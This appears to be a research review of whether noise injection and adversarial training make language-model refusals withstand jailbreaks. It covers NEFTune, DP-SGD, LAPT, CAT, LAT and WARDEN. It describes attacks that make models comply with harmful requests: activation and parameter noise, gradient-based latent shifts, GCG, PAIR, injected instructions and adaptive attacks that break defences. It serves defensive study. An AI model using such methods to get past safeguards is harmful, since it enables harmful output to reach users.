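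Adding noise during training improved the models' answers. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time without noise and 64.7% with it. Averaged over four datasets, the rate rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

The answers also grew longer, from 375 to 1,062 characters in the Alpaca case. Judges tend to prefer long answers, but length can't explain the whole improvement. Forcing an ordinary LLaMA-1 model to write answers of about that length raised its score from 32.4% to only 38.6%, while training with noise raised it to 62.0%. The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order, and preferred the noisy model's answer 88 times and the ordinary model's 30 times, with 22 draws.

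Jain and colleagues think the noise stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Their model trained with noise copied less of the exact wording of its training answers, which might make extraction prompts less effective. They didn't test that effect, and adding noise to embeddings doesn't guarantee privacy.

They didn't test jailbreaks either. They say they did not rigorously evaluate the effect on refusals, and warn that fine-tuning the safety-trained LLaMA-2-Chat this way may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

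One of their measurements suggests that the noise would do little against attacks that change words. They added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training texts and found the token nearest to each noisy embedding. At every noise strength used in their experiments, the nearest token was still the original one. The model was therefore never trained on an embedding that had moved even halfway towards another token, whereas an attacker who swaps a token moves its embedding the whole way, and GCG can swap twenty tokens.

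### Why random noise is weak practice for a chosen attack

The share of a random shift that falls in the most harmful direction is even smaller for a whole text than for a single embedding. A text of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 409,600 dimensions, so the share is typically 1/640 instead of 1/64. The chance that the share reaches 1/100 is about one in ten billion.

Suppose a model refuses a request as long as an internal score stays above zero. The score starts at 5 and falls by 10 for each unit the embeddings move in the most harmful direction. An attacker who could move the embeddings freely would need a shift of length 0.5 to bring the score to zero. A random shift of that length typically changes the score by 10 × 0.5/640, or about 0.008, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Even noise as long as NEFTune's changes it by only about 0.05. The model therefore trains on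 thousands of slightly disturbed texts on which the refusal never comes close to failing, so there is hardly anything to correct.

The same point shows up in the loss. If each coordinate receives independent noise of standard deviation s, the average loss is approximately

L + (s²/2) × (the sum of the loss's curvatures along all coordinates).

The slope drops out because random shifts go uphill as often as downhill. In the NEFTune example, s is about 0.0045 and s²/2 about 0.00001, so training does little to flatten the loss in any one dangerous direction. Worst-case perturbation training with shifts of length r instead penalises the steepest slope directly, because it approximately minimises L + r‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embeddings.

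Real attackers are limited to actual tokens, but they can still search for harmful ones, and random noise does no such search.

Random noise can still be better for other purposes. Jain and colleagues compared NEFTune with FreeLB, an older method that starts from a small random shift and then uses the gradient to make it more harmful. On one dataset, NEFTune scored 67.5% for answer quality, FreeLB 63.5% and ordinary fine-tuning 62.3%. FreeLB might well score higher than NEFTune on a test of robustness.

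All of this assumes that the model behaves almost linearly around the text, which is reasonable only for small shifts. A large random shift can push the model's internal values far from those that occurred in safety training, and refusals can then fail even if no one searched for a harmful direction.

### Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, used such large shifts both to attack models and to train them. Their attack adds a random shift to the activations at one layer while the model answers a harmful request. They rescale the shift to match the mean and standard deviation of the activations. This makes it exactly as long as the activations, which is large, although they describe the shifts as small.

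At the most vulnerable layer, random shifts got Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with 41% of harmful requests and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with 45%. Gradient-based shifts of the same length raised these rates to 82% and 74%. For one of the four models in this comparison, the version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training, gradient-based shifts did no better than random ones (64% against 69%).

The comparison mostly supports the argument about directions, but the printed formula complicates it. The formula adds the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer, and a small step in that direction makes the harmful answer less likely. Either the software uses the opposite sign, or the shifts are too large for the gradient to reliably predict their effect.

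Gu and colleagues also report much higher success rates, such as 96% for random shifts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For these rates, they counted a request as a success if the attack worked at any layer, which gives the attacker 32 tries on this model. Their judge, another language model, matched human labels only 79% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, independently at each layer, those errors alone would produce a rate of 97%, so the rates for a single layer are more informative.

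The defence, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), works as follows:

1. Attack each model at every layer and keep the cases in which a safe answer became unsafe. This gave 4,862 cases across eight models, of which 60% were for training.
2. For each training case, add a random shift at the layer where the attack had worked, and train the model to give its original safe answer anyway. This lasts only 20 steps.
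3. Average the trained parameters with the original ones, giving the trained ones a weight of at most 0.5. The researchers chose the largest weight that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, within five points of the original.

Each shift has a random direction, but training applies the shifts mostly to layers that have already failed. The table shows the results on the remaining 40% of cases. Attack success is the average for the most vulnerable layer and its nearest neighbours, and GSM8K tests school maths.

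| Model | Weight of trained parameters | Attack success, before and after | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.2 | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.2 | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
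| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

(For Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, the paper prints a drop of 12 points, but its own averages differ by 19.)

The improvement was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept only a tenth of the change from training. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the noise, because LAPT also gives a model extra training in answering harmful requests safely, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same answers without shifts. They also didn't check whether the trained models refuse more harmless requests, and maths problems and everyday-knowledge questions wouldn't reveal this.

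Results on two other collections of harmful requests were uneven. On 420 AdvBench requests that the researchers had not used to build their dataset, the success rate fell from 7.4% to 1.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 45.5% to 44.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HEx-PHI, it fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen and from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama. Gu and colleagues don't specify whether they disturbed the activations in these tests, but they probably did, because they describe Llama as almost always safe on such requests without the disturbance.

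GCG was tested only on models without LAPT. It succeeded against 14% to 38% of requests by itself and 69% to 96% when combined with random activation shifts. It is therefore still unknown whether a model trained with LAPT resists GCG, the quizmaster prompt or any other jailbreak.

### Activation noise can weaken refusals

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to every layer of finished models while the models answered undisguised harmful requests. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers repeated the test twelve times at each noise level. The table gives the highest average rate of unsafe answers for each model.

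| Model | No noise | With noise | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 27%, but its detailed results show increases of about 30 percentage points for both Llama models. Noise levels can't be compared between models because activations can be much larger in one model than in another. The researchers also chose noise levels that had produced a clear change in a trial run while keeping the text readable, so the table shows results for noise selected for its disruptive effect. They checked answers by hand because Llama Guard 2 can mistake incoherent text for harmful text.

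Qwen2.5 was an exception. As the noise grew, it went straight from coherent refusals to gibberish or silence, without giving harmful answers in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness had built refusals more deeply into the model. This is a guess, since Qwen2.5 also had more than twice as much pre-training data as Qwen2. The resistance also isn't general, since the large single-layer shifts used by Gu and colleagues got the same 7-billion-parameter version to comply with 45% of requests.

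The abstract also states that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. The experiment behind this claim fine-tuned Gemma 2B on maths problems, varying the number of passes and the amount of unique data. Under strong noise, all versions solved about the same share of problems. The experiment didn't measure refusals, though they may behave the same way.

Shahani and Scheutz's results show that adding noise to a safety-trained model's activations can be harmful. Their models had not been trained with this noise, so the results don't rule out such training as a defence. They propose adding noise during safety training as future work.

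### Noise in the parameters

DP-SGD leaves noise in the parameters, so tests of parameter noise come closest to it. They point in both directions.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports tests of LLaMA2, with and without slight changes to its parameters, against jailbreaks from a public collection. Only six of these prompts were supposed to work against LLaMA2, and four of them (67%) worked against the unchanged model. Some of the changed models were much safer, as were some changed versions of Vicuna-7B, another open model from 2023.

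With only six prompts, each one changes the success rate by 17 points. The prompts were chosen because they had worked against the original LLaMA2, so changing the model was more likely to lower their success rate than raise it. An attacker who can query the changed model could look for new prompts that work on it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found the opposite effect with ordinary harmful requests. They added random noise to the parameters or activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and also tested quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They took the requests from HarmBench and scored the answers in three ways: with the classifier made for HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3, and with a check for standard refusal phrases.

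| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Parameter noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| 4-bit parameters and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

(Here α is the size of the noise relative to the spread of the activations.)

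Between the third and fourth rows, the rate rose by 25 points according to Llama Guard 3 but fell by 2 according to the HarmBench classifier. Perplexity also rose, so the most likely explanation is that the model stopped refusing but gave little useful harmful content. A paper that used only one of these judges could report either a large drop in safety or a slight improvement, depending on which it used.

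The two studies conflict partly because they selected different kinds of prompts. Shahani and Scheutz used requests that already had high refusal rates, so noise could hardly make the model safer. The LLaMA2 test used jailbreak prompts selected because they worked, which left little room for noise to increase their success. A fair test of DP-SGD would need both kinds of prompt, as well as a new attack on the noisy model.

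DP-SGD adds noise during training, so later steps can repair some of the damage, which cannot happen when noise is added to a finished model. But those steps follow the gradient of the fine-tuning data. If a pottery studio uses DP-SGD to fine-tune an assistant on its emails, the noise can weaken both the model's knowledge of glazes and kilns and its refusal to reveal crossword answers. Training on the emails helps restore the knowledge but not the refusal, because the emails include no examples of refusing.

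It is hard to estimate how much damage to expect. Suppose a developer uses DP-Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 for 400 steps and noise dominates the gradients. Each parameter would drift by roughly 0.00001 × √400, or 0.0002, which is 1% of a parameter whose size is 0.02. This drift can't be compared with the σ = 2 used by Liu and colleagues. Their σ must be in some smaller unit, because noise with a literal size of 2 would be much larger than a language model's parameters.

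### Training against parameter noise

Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals survive such disturbances, using a training method that relies on random noise in the parameters. They first gave the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training. Then they applied zeroth-order refinement, which estimates a useful update without computing a gradient. Each step draws a random direction v, measures the loss L a short distance β to either side of the current parameters θ, and moves towards the lower side:

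θ ← θ − η × [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)]/(2β) × v.

Training with random noise added to the weights θ lowers the loss, on average, over a small neighbourhood of θ instead of at a single point. A model that still refuses after small random changes to its weights should have a low loss throughout that neighbourhood.

Zeroth-order refinement measures how a random vector affects the loss on a batch and keeps only a movement that lowers it. DP-SGD adds its noise regardless of the effect on the loss, so success with zeroth-order refinement wouldn't imply success with DP-SGD.

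To choose which layers to refine, the researchers perturbed one layer at a time, measured how much the loss on safety examples rose, and updated only the layers where it rose most. The next table shows the rates of harmful answers, as classified by Llama Guard 3.

| Disturbance | Original | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Parameter noise, σ = 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
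| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| 4-bit parameters and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Refinement added between one and seven points. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 300 requests, so one point would be about three requests. Refining all layers instead of the selected ones didn't change any of the three judges' results under parameter noise at σ = 2, which is surprising because the method trains with parameter noise.

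To separate the effect of refinement from that of extra training, Liu and colleagues compared 100 ordinary steps followed by ten refinement steps with 110 ordinary steps. The average success rate was lower with refinement under every disturbance. Refinement took only 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 seconds for safety training. The researchers also prove that one refinement step reduces the expected harm from parameter noise, but they assume that safety training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which 100 steps on a large model are unlikely to achieve.

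Like LAPT, the training makes the model more resistant to disturbances of its internal values. These tests used plain requests, which the attacker didn't rewrite to get around the defence.

### Noise only when the model answers

Some defences, such as SmoothLLM, use randomness when a model responds rather than during training. RESTA, a method from 2025, adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings and combines the resulting predictions for each token of the answer.

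Combining several noisy runs could avoid some of the harm that Shahani and Scheutz found with single runs. If noise turns a refusal into compliance in 30% of runs, a majority vote among five independent runs results in compliance only 16% of the time. But voting also makes the model's most common response more common, so if a jailbreak works in 70% of noisy runs, the same vote raises its success rate to 84%. The quizmaster prompt could easily work despite noise weak enough for the model to understand ordinary questions.

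*DP-Fusion* (2025) applies differential privacy to a prompt without adding noise to the model. The user or developer marks some tokens as untrusted or private. The model computes its next-token probabilities with and without the marked tokens, and the method blends the two to keep the marked tokens' influence on the result within a set bound.

For example, an injected instruction might raise the probability of its own next word from 0.1% to 90%. If the blend gives the full prompt a weight of 1%, the word's probability is only about 1%. The model is then extremely unlikely to copy a ten-word instruction in full, whereas at 90% per word it would do so about 35% of the time.

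The researchers tested this method on Qwen 2.5 7B, using injected text wrapped in markers that made it look like a system instruction. At three strict bounds, the attack success rate was 0%. They also report an average of 51.9% with the method and 51.2% without it, presumably at looser bounds, and suspect the blending itself caused the small increase.

These attacks are closer to prompt injections than to jailbreaks, the paper's term for them. An attack counted as successful only if the model repeated the injected text word for word. If a web page told an assistant to recommend a brand of flour and the assistant did so in its own words, the attack would be counted as a failure.

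The test also gave the defence the location of the poisoned passage. A developer who knew that location could delete the passage. In practice, the developer would have to mark the whole web page as untrusted, and a strict bound would then limit the useful content along with the attack. For example, it would limit the word "sourdough" in a summary of the bread page as much as the advertisement for flour.

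## Whether robustness lasts against new attacks

After a developer trains the puzzle assistant to refuse the quizmaster prompt and confirms that it does, the assistant may protect crossword answers in general, or it may only have learned to recognise quizmaster prompts. Researchers use three kinds of test, each harder than the last, to find out which.

The easiest test applies known attacks to new requests. The developer trains the assistant on quizmaster prompts about Monday's crossword, then tests it on quizmaster prompts about Tuesday's. If it refuses, it has learned more than a list of particular requests to refuse.

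A harder test uses types of attack not used in training, such as asking for the solutions in Base64. Passing it shows that the protection extends to some new types of attack, but only those the tester thought of.

The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows that the assistant was trained on role-play might instead ask it to correct a grid of deliberately wrong answers, and revise the wording after every refusal. One reliable attack shows that the defence has failed. If no attack works, the strength of the evidence for the defence depends on the attackers' skill and how many attempts they had.

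### Why a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of testing new defences on old collections of jailbreaks. These prompts worked on some earlier model, and the developers of a new defence may have seen them. It also criticises running a general attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

If a defence stops 999 of every 1,000 possible disguises, a test of 40 chosen at random has a 96% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who keeps trying will find one after about 1,000 attempts on average. Even if attackers chose at random, 40 failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence.

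In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) ran tests of varying difficulty on CC-Delta, a defence that adjusts selected internal features of a model while it answers. They chose the features using five hand-written attacks on half of their 808 harmful requests, then tested the defence on the other half with twelve attacks, seven of them new. They also tested it with PAIR, in which a second language model revises a jailbreak for up to twenty turns in response to the target's answers.

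The safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness of the answers. With settings that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than ten points, CC-Delta scored between 63% and 74% on the twelve fixed attacks, depending on the model, compared with 53% to 68% without a defence. Under PAIR, it scored between 25% and 36%, compared with 17% to 22% without a defence. PAIR adapts to the target model's answers but was not designed to defeat CC-Delta, so an attack built for that purpose might lower the scores further.

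### Training on the most harmful disturbance

Researchers have rarely run tests like these on models trained with random noise, and the jailbreak experiments described earlier include no adaptive attack on such a model. Worst-case perturbation training is a different technique with a longer test record, and its results give some idea of how well training on perturbed internal values can prepare a model for new prompts.

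Its objective is

min over θ of the average, across training examples, of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ; h + δ, y)].

h is the embeddings or activations of a text, y is the desired answer, and δ is a shift no longer than r. The inner step searches for the shift that raises the loss most, and the outer step changes the parameters θ to lower the loss despite that shift. Random-noise training replaces the maximum with an average over random shifts.

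Two versions of this method date from 2024. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts activations at one or more internal layers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes CAT in detail. Assogba and colleagues give their LAT settings for chat models, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives LAT settings for text classifiers.

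| | CAT, chat models | LAT, chat models | LAT, classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Fu and Wang | Assogba and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| Place of the shift | Embeddings of a harmful request | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Last 20 tokens at layer 4 or 8 |
| Size limit | Length 0.05 for each token | Length 6 | Length 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the model |
| Inner search | Projected gradient descent | 16 steps of projected gradient descent | 8 steps, each a fifth of the limit |
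| Loss that protects usefulness | Loss on good answers to ordinary instructions | None in the stated objective | Loss on the undisturbed text |

In CAT, the inner search makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. Training then minimises

α × log(probability of the harmful answer / probability of a safe answer) − log(probability of a good answer to an ordinary instruction).

The first term uses the shifted request, and α sets its weight. Without the second term, a model could do well by refusing everything. LAT for chat models also makes harmless answers more likely than harmful ones under the shift, but a model can't learn to keep answering ordinary questions from harmful requests alone.

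If CAT works better against jailbreaks than NEFTune, the reason might be the direction of its shifts or its examples of safe answers, which NEFTune's ordinary fine-tuning data don't include. The reason can't be longer shifts, because CAT moves each token's embedding by at most 0.05, while the random noise in the earlier NEFTune example moved it by about 0.29, nearly six times as far.

### Continuous adversarial training on six models

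An attacker changes words, while CAT changes embeddings by amounts that needn't correspond to any word. To explain why one might prepare a model for the other, Fu and Wang analysed a simplified language model. It reads N worked examples of a linear relationship and predicts the answer to a new case, a task that researchers call in-context learning. The attacker alters the last M examples by up to ρ each, and training shifts the examples' embeddings by up to r. Under certain assumptions, the error under attack is at most of the order of

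(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + r⁴), plus a constant.

The σ values are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger r lowers the bound, so training on shifted embeddings can help against altered inputs.

However, the bound doesn't explain how well CAT works on real models. The singular values come from training and may change with r. The added constant remains no matter how large r becomes. In the experiments, r is 0.05, so r⁴ is only about 0.000006, which makes little difference to the fraction unless σ_min is also very small.

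Based on the formula, Fu and Wang propose an improvement called ER-CAT. It adds a penalty that grows as the singular values become more unequal, so that training avoids both very large and very small ones.

CAT and ER-CAT were tested on 100 harmful requests with six attacks. GCG and three others add tokens to a request, DeepInception uses hand-written prompts, and PAIR rewrites the request. CAT's training data contained no written jailbreaks, so all six were new types of attack. The table shows the published attack success rates, averaged over the six attacks. Answer quality is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

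| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Answer quality: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
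| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

(The paper's description of the experiment lists Llama-3-8B in place of Llama-3.1-8B.)

CAT reduced the average attack success rate on every model. DeepInception's success rate fell from between 15% and 59% to at most 8%. This is good evidence that the training can protect against unfamiliar prompts. Answer quality also fell, by amounts ranging from 14 points for Qwen to 75 for Mistral. The published scores don't separate needless refusals from worse answers.

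No model had both lower attack success and better answers with ER-CAT than with CAT. ER-CAT had lower attack success on Llama-2 and Qwen and better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. On the other two models, it was slightly or clearly worse on both measures. Fu and Wang still conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off.

The penalty may not be what improved Vicuna's and Mistral's answers, because ER-CAT also put much less weight on safety relative to usefulness than CAT did. Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT. When they varied the strength of the penalty on Vicuna and Qwen, the results changed without a clear trend.

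The success rates are averages over five attempts with each jailbreak, so an attacker who needs only one success may do better. After CAT, GCG succeeded in 20.6% of attempts against Qwen. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 68% of the time. If the same requests succeeded every time and the rest always failed, that figure would stay at 20.6%, and the reported average would be the same in both cases.

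### Giving difficult examples more weight

Ordinary CAT gives every harmful request in a batch the same weight, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may have little effect on training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives such requests more weight. It effectively weights each example in proportion to e^(L/s), where L is the example's loss under the worst shift and s controls how uneven the weights are.

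If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 71% of the weight when s = 1 and 29%, close to an equal share, when s = 10. WARDEN limits how far the weights can move from equality, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It either learns s along with the model or recalculates it at each step.

The researchers added this weighting to CAT and to two related methods, CAPO and MixAT. CAPO trains the model to prefer safe answers while keeping it close to the original model, and doesn't use a separate set of ordinary instructions. MixAT combines shifted embeddings with rewritten prompts. The researchers tested the models on 40 harmful requests, asked directly or disguised using human-written jailbreaks or the automated attacks GCG and AutoDAN. They measured over-refusal on a separate set of 40 simple, harmless requests. The table shows selected results.

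| Model | Training | Average attack success | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, weighting learned | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, weighting calculated | 4.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 85.6% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO, weighting learned | 19.8% | 55% |
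| Zephyr-7B | CAPO, weighting calculated | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT, weighting learned | 0% | 100% |

Two of these models have an attack success rate of zero, but one scores 65% on harmless requests and the other 100%. Without the last column, they would look equally good. The weighting did not always cause over-refusal. On Mistral-7B, it reduced CAT's average attack success from 10.0% to under 6%, while the score on harmless requests fell only from 100% to 95%.

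Small differences in this experiment mean little, because a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points. The researchers also tested a published copy of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT. Its attack success rate was 1.3% and its harmless score 85%, compared with 6.3% and 100% for the copy they trained themselves. The 5-point gap in attack success rate is larger than the improvement from 6.3% to 4.5% with calculated weights. GCG succeeded on nine requests (22.5%) against their own CAT model, compared with four (10%) against the original Llama-3-8B.

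Zhang, Birrell and colleagues warn that extra weight on the attacks seen in training doesn't guarantee protection from substantially different ones.

### Cheaper training and a shorter search

He and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation LAT requires. They freeze a text classifier and train only a small correction to its activations, within a space of 64 dimensions. They also search for harmful shifts on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed. On film reviews, this method trained at most 0.02% as many parameters as the full model contains and used an average of 29.6% less computation per step than LAT.

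The table gives GCG's success rate at making each classifier change a correct answer.

| Model | No defence | LAT | CAT | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 19% | 33% |

The low-rank method saves computation but is less robust than LAT on all three models. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 94% or higher.

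This version of GCG was weak because it tested only 1,280 candidates, 128 in each of ten rounds. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original attack uses 256,000 queries, 512 in each of 500 steps, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. A longer search might raise all of these success rates.

LAT did not protect every classifier even from the short search. On PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against Pythia trained with LAT and 92% against Pythia with no defence. The low-rank method reduced this to 52%, and R2D2, which trains on prompts that GCG has found, reduced it to 4%. He and colleagues think training on shifted activations prepares a model poorly for a suffix almost as long as the text itself. A GCG suffix added to a short jailbreak request may pose the same problem, although the experiment didn't test chat models.

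The researchers also found that the defence's position matters. GCG succeeded 61% of the time against Pythia on film reviews when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20. An attacker who knows which tokens and layers the defence covers might look for a way around it, and He and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### An outside test of latent adversarial training

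Assogba and colleagues trained four chat models with LAT as a comparison for CC-Delta. They had not developed LAT, so they had less reason than its inventors to show it at its best. The next table shows results before and after LAT. The safety score covers the twelve fixed attacks, and fluency measures the readability of answers to undisguised harmful requests.

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
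|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.9% → 91.3% | 65.7% → 44.6% | 100% → 95.2% | 56.8% → 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.2% → 99.3% | 81.1% → 25.7% | 100% → 86.1% | 72.3% → 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.5% → 99.8% | 84.5% → 17.4% | 99.8% → 31.6% | 68.2% → 58.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 53.3% → 79.5% | 80.2% → 76.5% | 99.8% → 100% | 74.3% → 72.7% |

Llama scored almost perfectly on safety, but it lost most of its ability to follow instructions, and many of its answers to harmful requests were hard to read. The safety measure counts nonsense as safe, which makes the score less impressive. Qwen's safety improved less, but the model remained about as useful as before.

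The same size limit of 6 applied to all four models. Because activations differ in scale between models, this limit may have been mild for Qwen and severe for Llama, and adjusting it for each model might have given LAT a better balance. The comparison with CC-Delta is also uneven because LAT had about twice as much training data, while CC-Delta's strength could be adjusted after training. Assogba and colleagues didn't report PAIR results for LAT, so the comparison covers only fixed attacks.

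They also measured over-refusal with about 16,000 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse. CC-Delta was mostly competitive with or better than the nearest alternative, and they describe the remaining methods' trade-offs as substantially worse. They chart these results without giving exact figures for LAT.

As with LAPT, none of these experiments on chat models separates the effect of the shifts from the effect of extra training on safe answers. Separating them would require training a second model on the same answers without shifts and a third with random shifts of the same length. The third model would also be the fairest available test of random embedding noise.

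### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

This finding doesn't directly cover DP-SGD or random noise. The training-based defences in the study were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train the model on examples of attacks. Other defences, such as Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt. The failures are a good reason to distrust a defence tested only against fixed prompts, but they don't show how often attacks would succeed against a model trained with noise, CAT or LAT.

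A developer might argue that an imperfect defence is still useful, because attacks take time and money. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 refused jailbreak attempts. If noisy training cuts the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average instead of five. That could deter a casual user and give the provider more chances to notice a determined one.

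A defence that makes jailbreaks harder to find helps much less if the attacker can download the model, since nobody can then count the attempts or close an account. It also helps less if one successful prompt works for many requests, because the attacker can share it and others don't have to search for their own.

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take an infeasible amount of computation, but they don't count it as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible standard for a claim that a model is robust. A developer who claims only to make attacks harder needs different evidence, such as the number of queries and hours that skilled attackers need with and without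 the defence. No such measurements appear to exist for DP-SGD.

### A decisive test for clipping and noise

The best experiment would start with one safety-trained model and fine-tune copies of it on the same harmless data in four ways:

| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| **No clipping** | Ordinary fine-tuning | Noise only |
| **Per-example clipping** | Clipping only | DP-SGD |

All four arms would use the same batches and trainable parameters. The noise-only arm has no clipping bound to scale its noise, so it should receive noise of the same absolute size as in the DP-SGD arm. Unclipped gradients may be longer, so the researchers should also report the length of the noise relative to the gradient in each arm.

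An experiment with four training conditions can separate the individual effects of clipping and noise from the effect of combining them. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 30% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 24% with clipping, 27% with noise and 15% with both. If the separate reductions of six and three points added up, the rate with both would be 21%. The further drop of six points would come from using them together.

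Each arm needs its own search for a good learning rate and number of steps, with the same budget. The researchers would then compare models that perform equally well on the new task, on general instructions and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The puzzle assistant, for example, should still give hints. Otherwise, a model could seem robust because it had learned less or refused more. If no DP-SGD model can match the others' usefulness, the report should present that as a result and show the whole trade-off between attack success and usefulness.

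Training with noise is random, so each arm needs several models trained with different seeds. If attack success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of four points, five seeds per arm give a 95% margin of error of about six points on the difference between two arms. Twenty seeds per arm reduce it to less than three. The error also depends on the number of requests. At a 20% success rate, sampling alone gives a standard error of about six points with 40 requests and two points with 400.

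Training so many copies would be feasible at this scale. Fu and Wang trained each model with CAT in less than 17 minutes. DP-SGD would need a separate estimate, but the attacks would probably use most of the compute.

The fine-tuning data contain no jailbreaks, but researchers could still favour one arm by choosing its settings after seeing attack results. They should choose all settings without using results from the final attacks. The final attacks should include hand-written role-play, translation, GCG, PAIR and prompt injection, with results reported separately for each.

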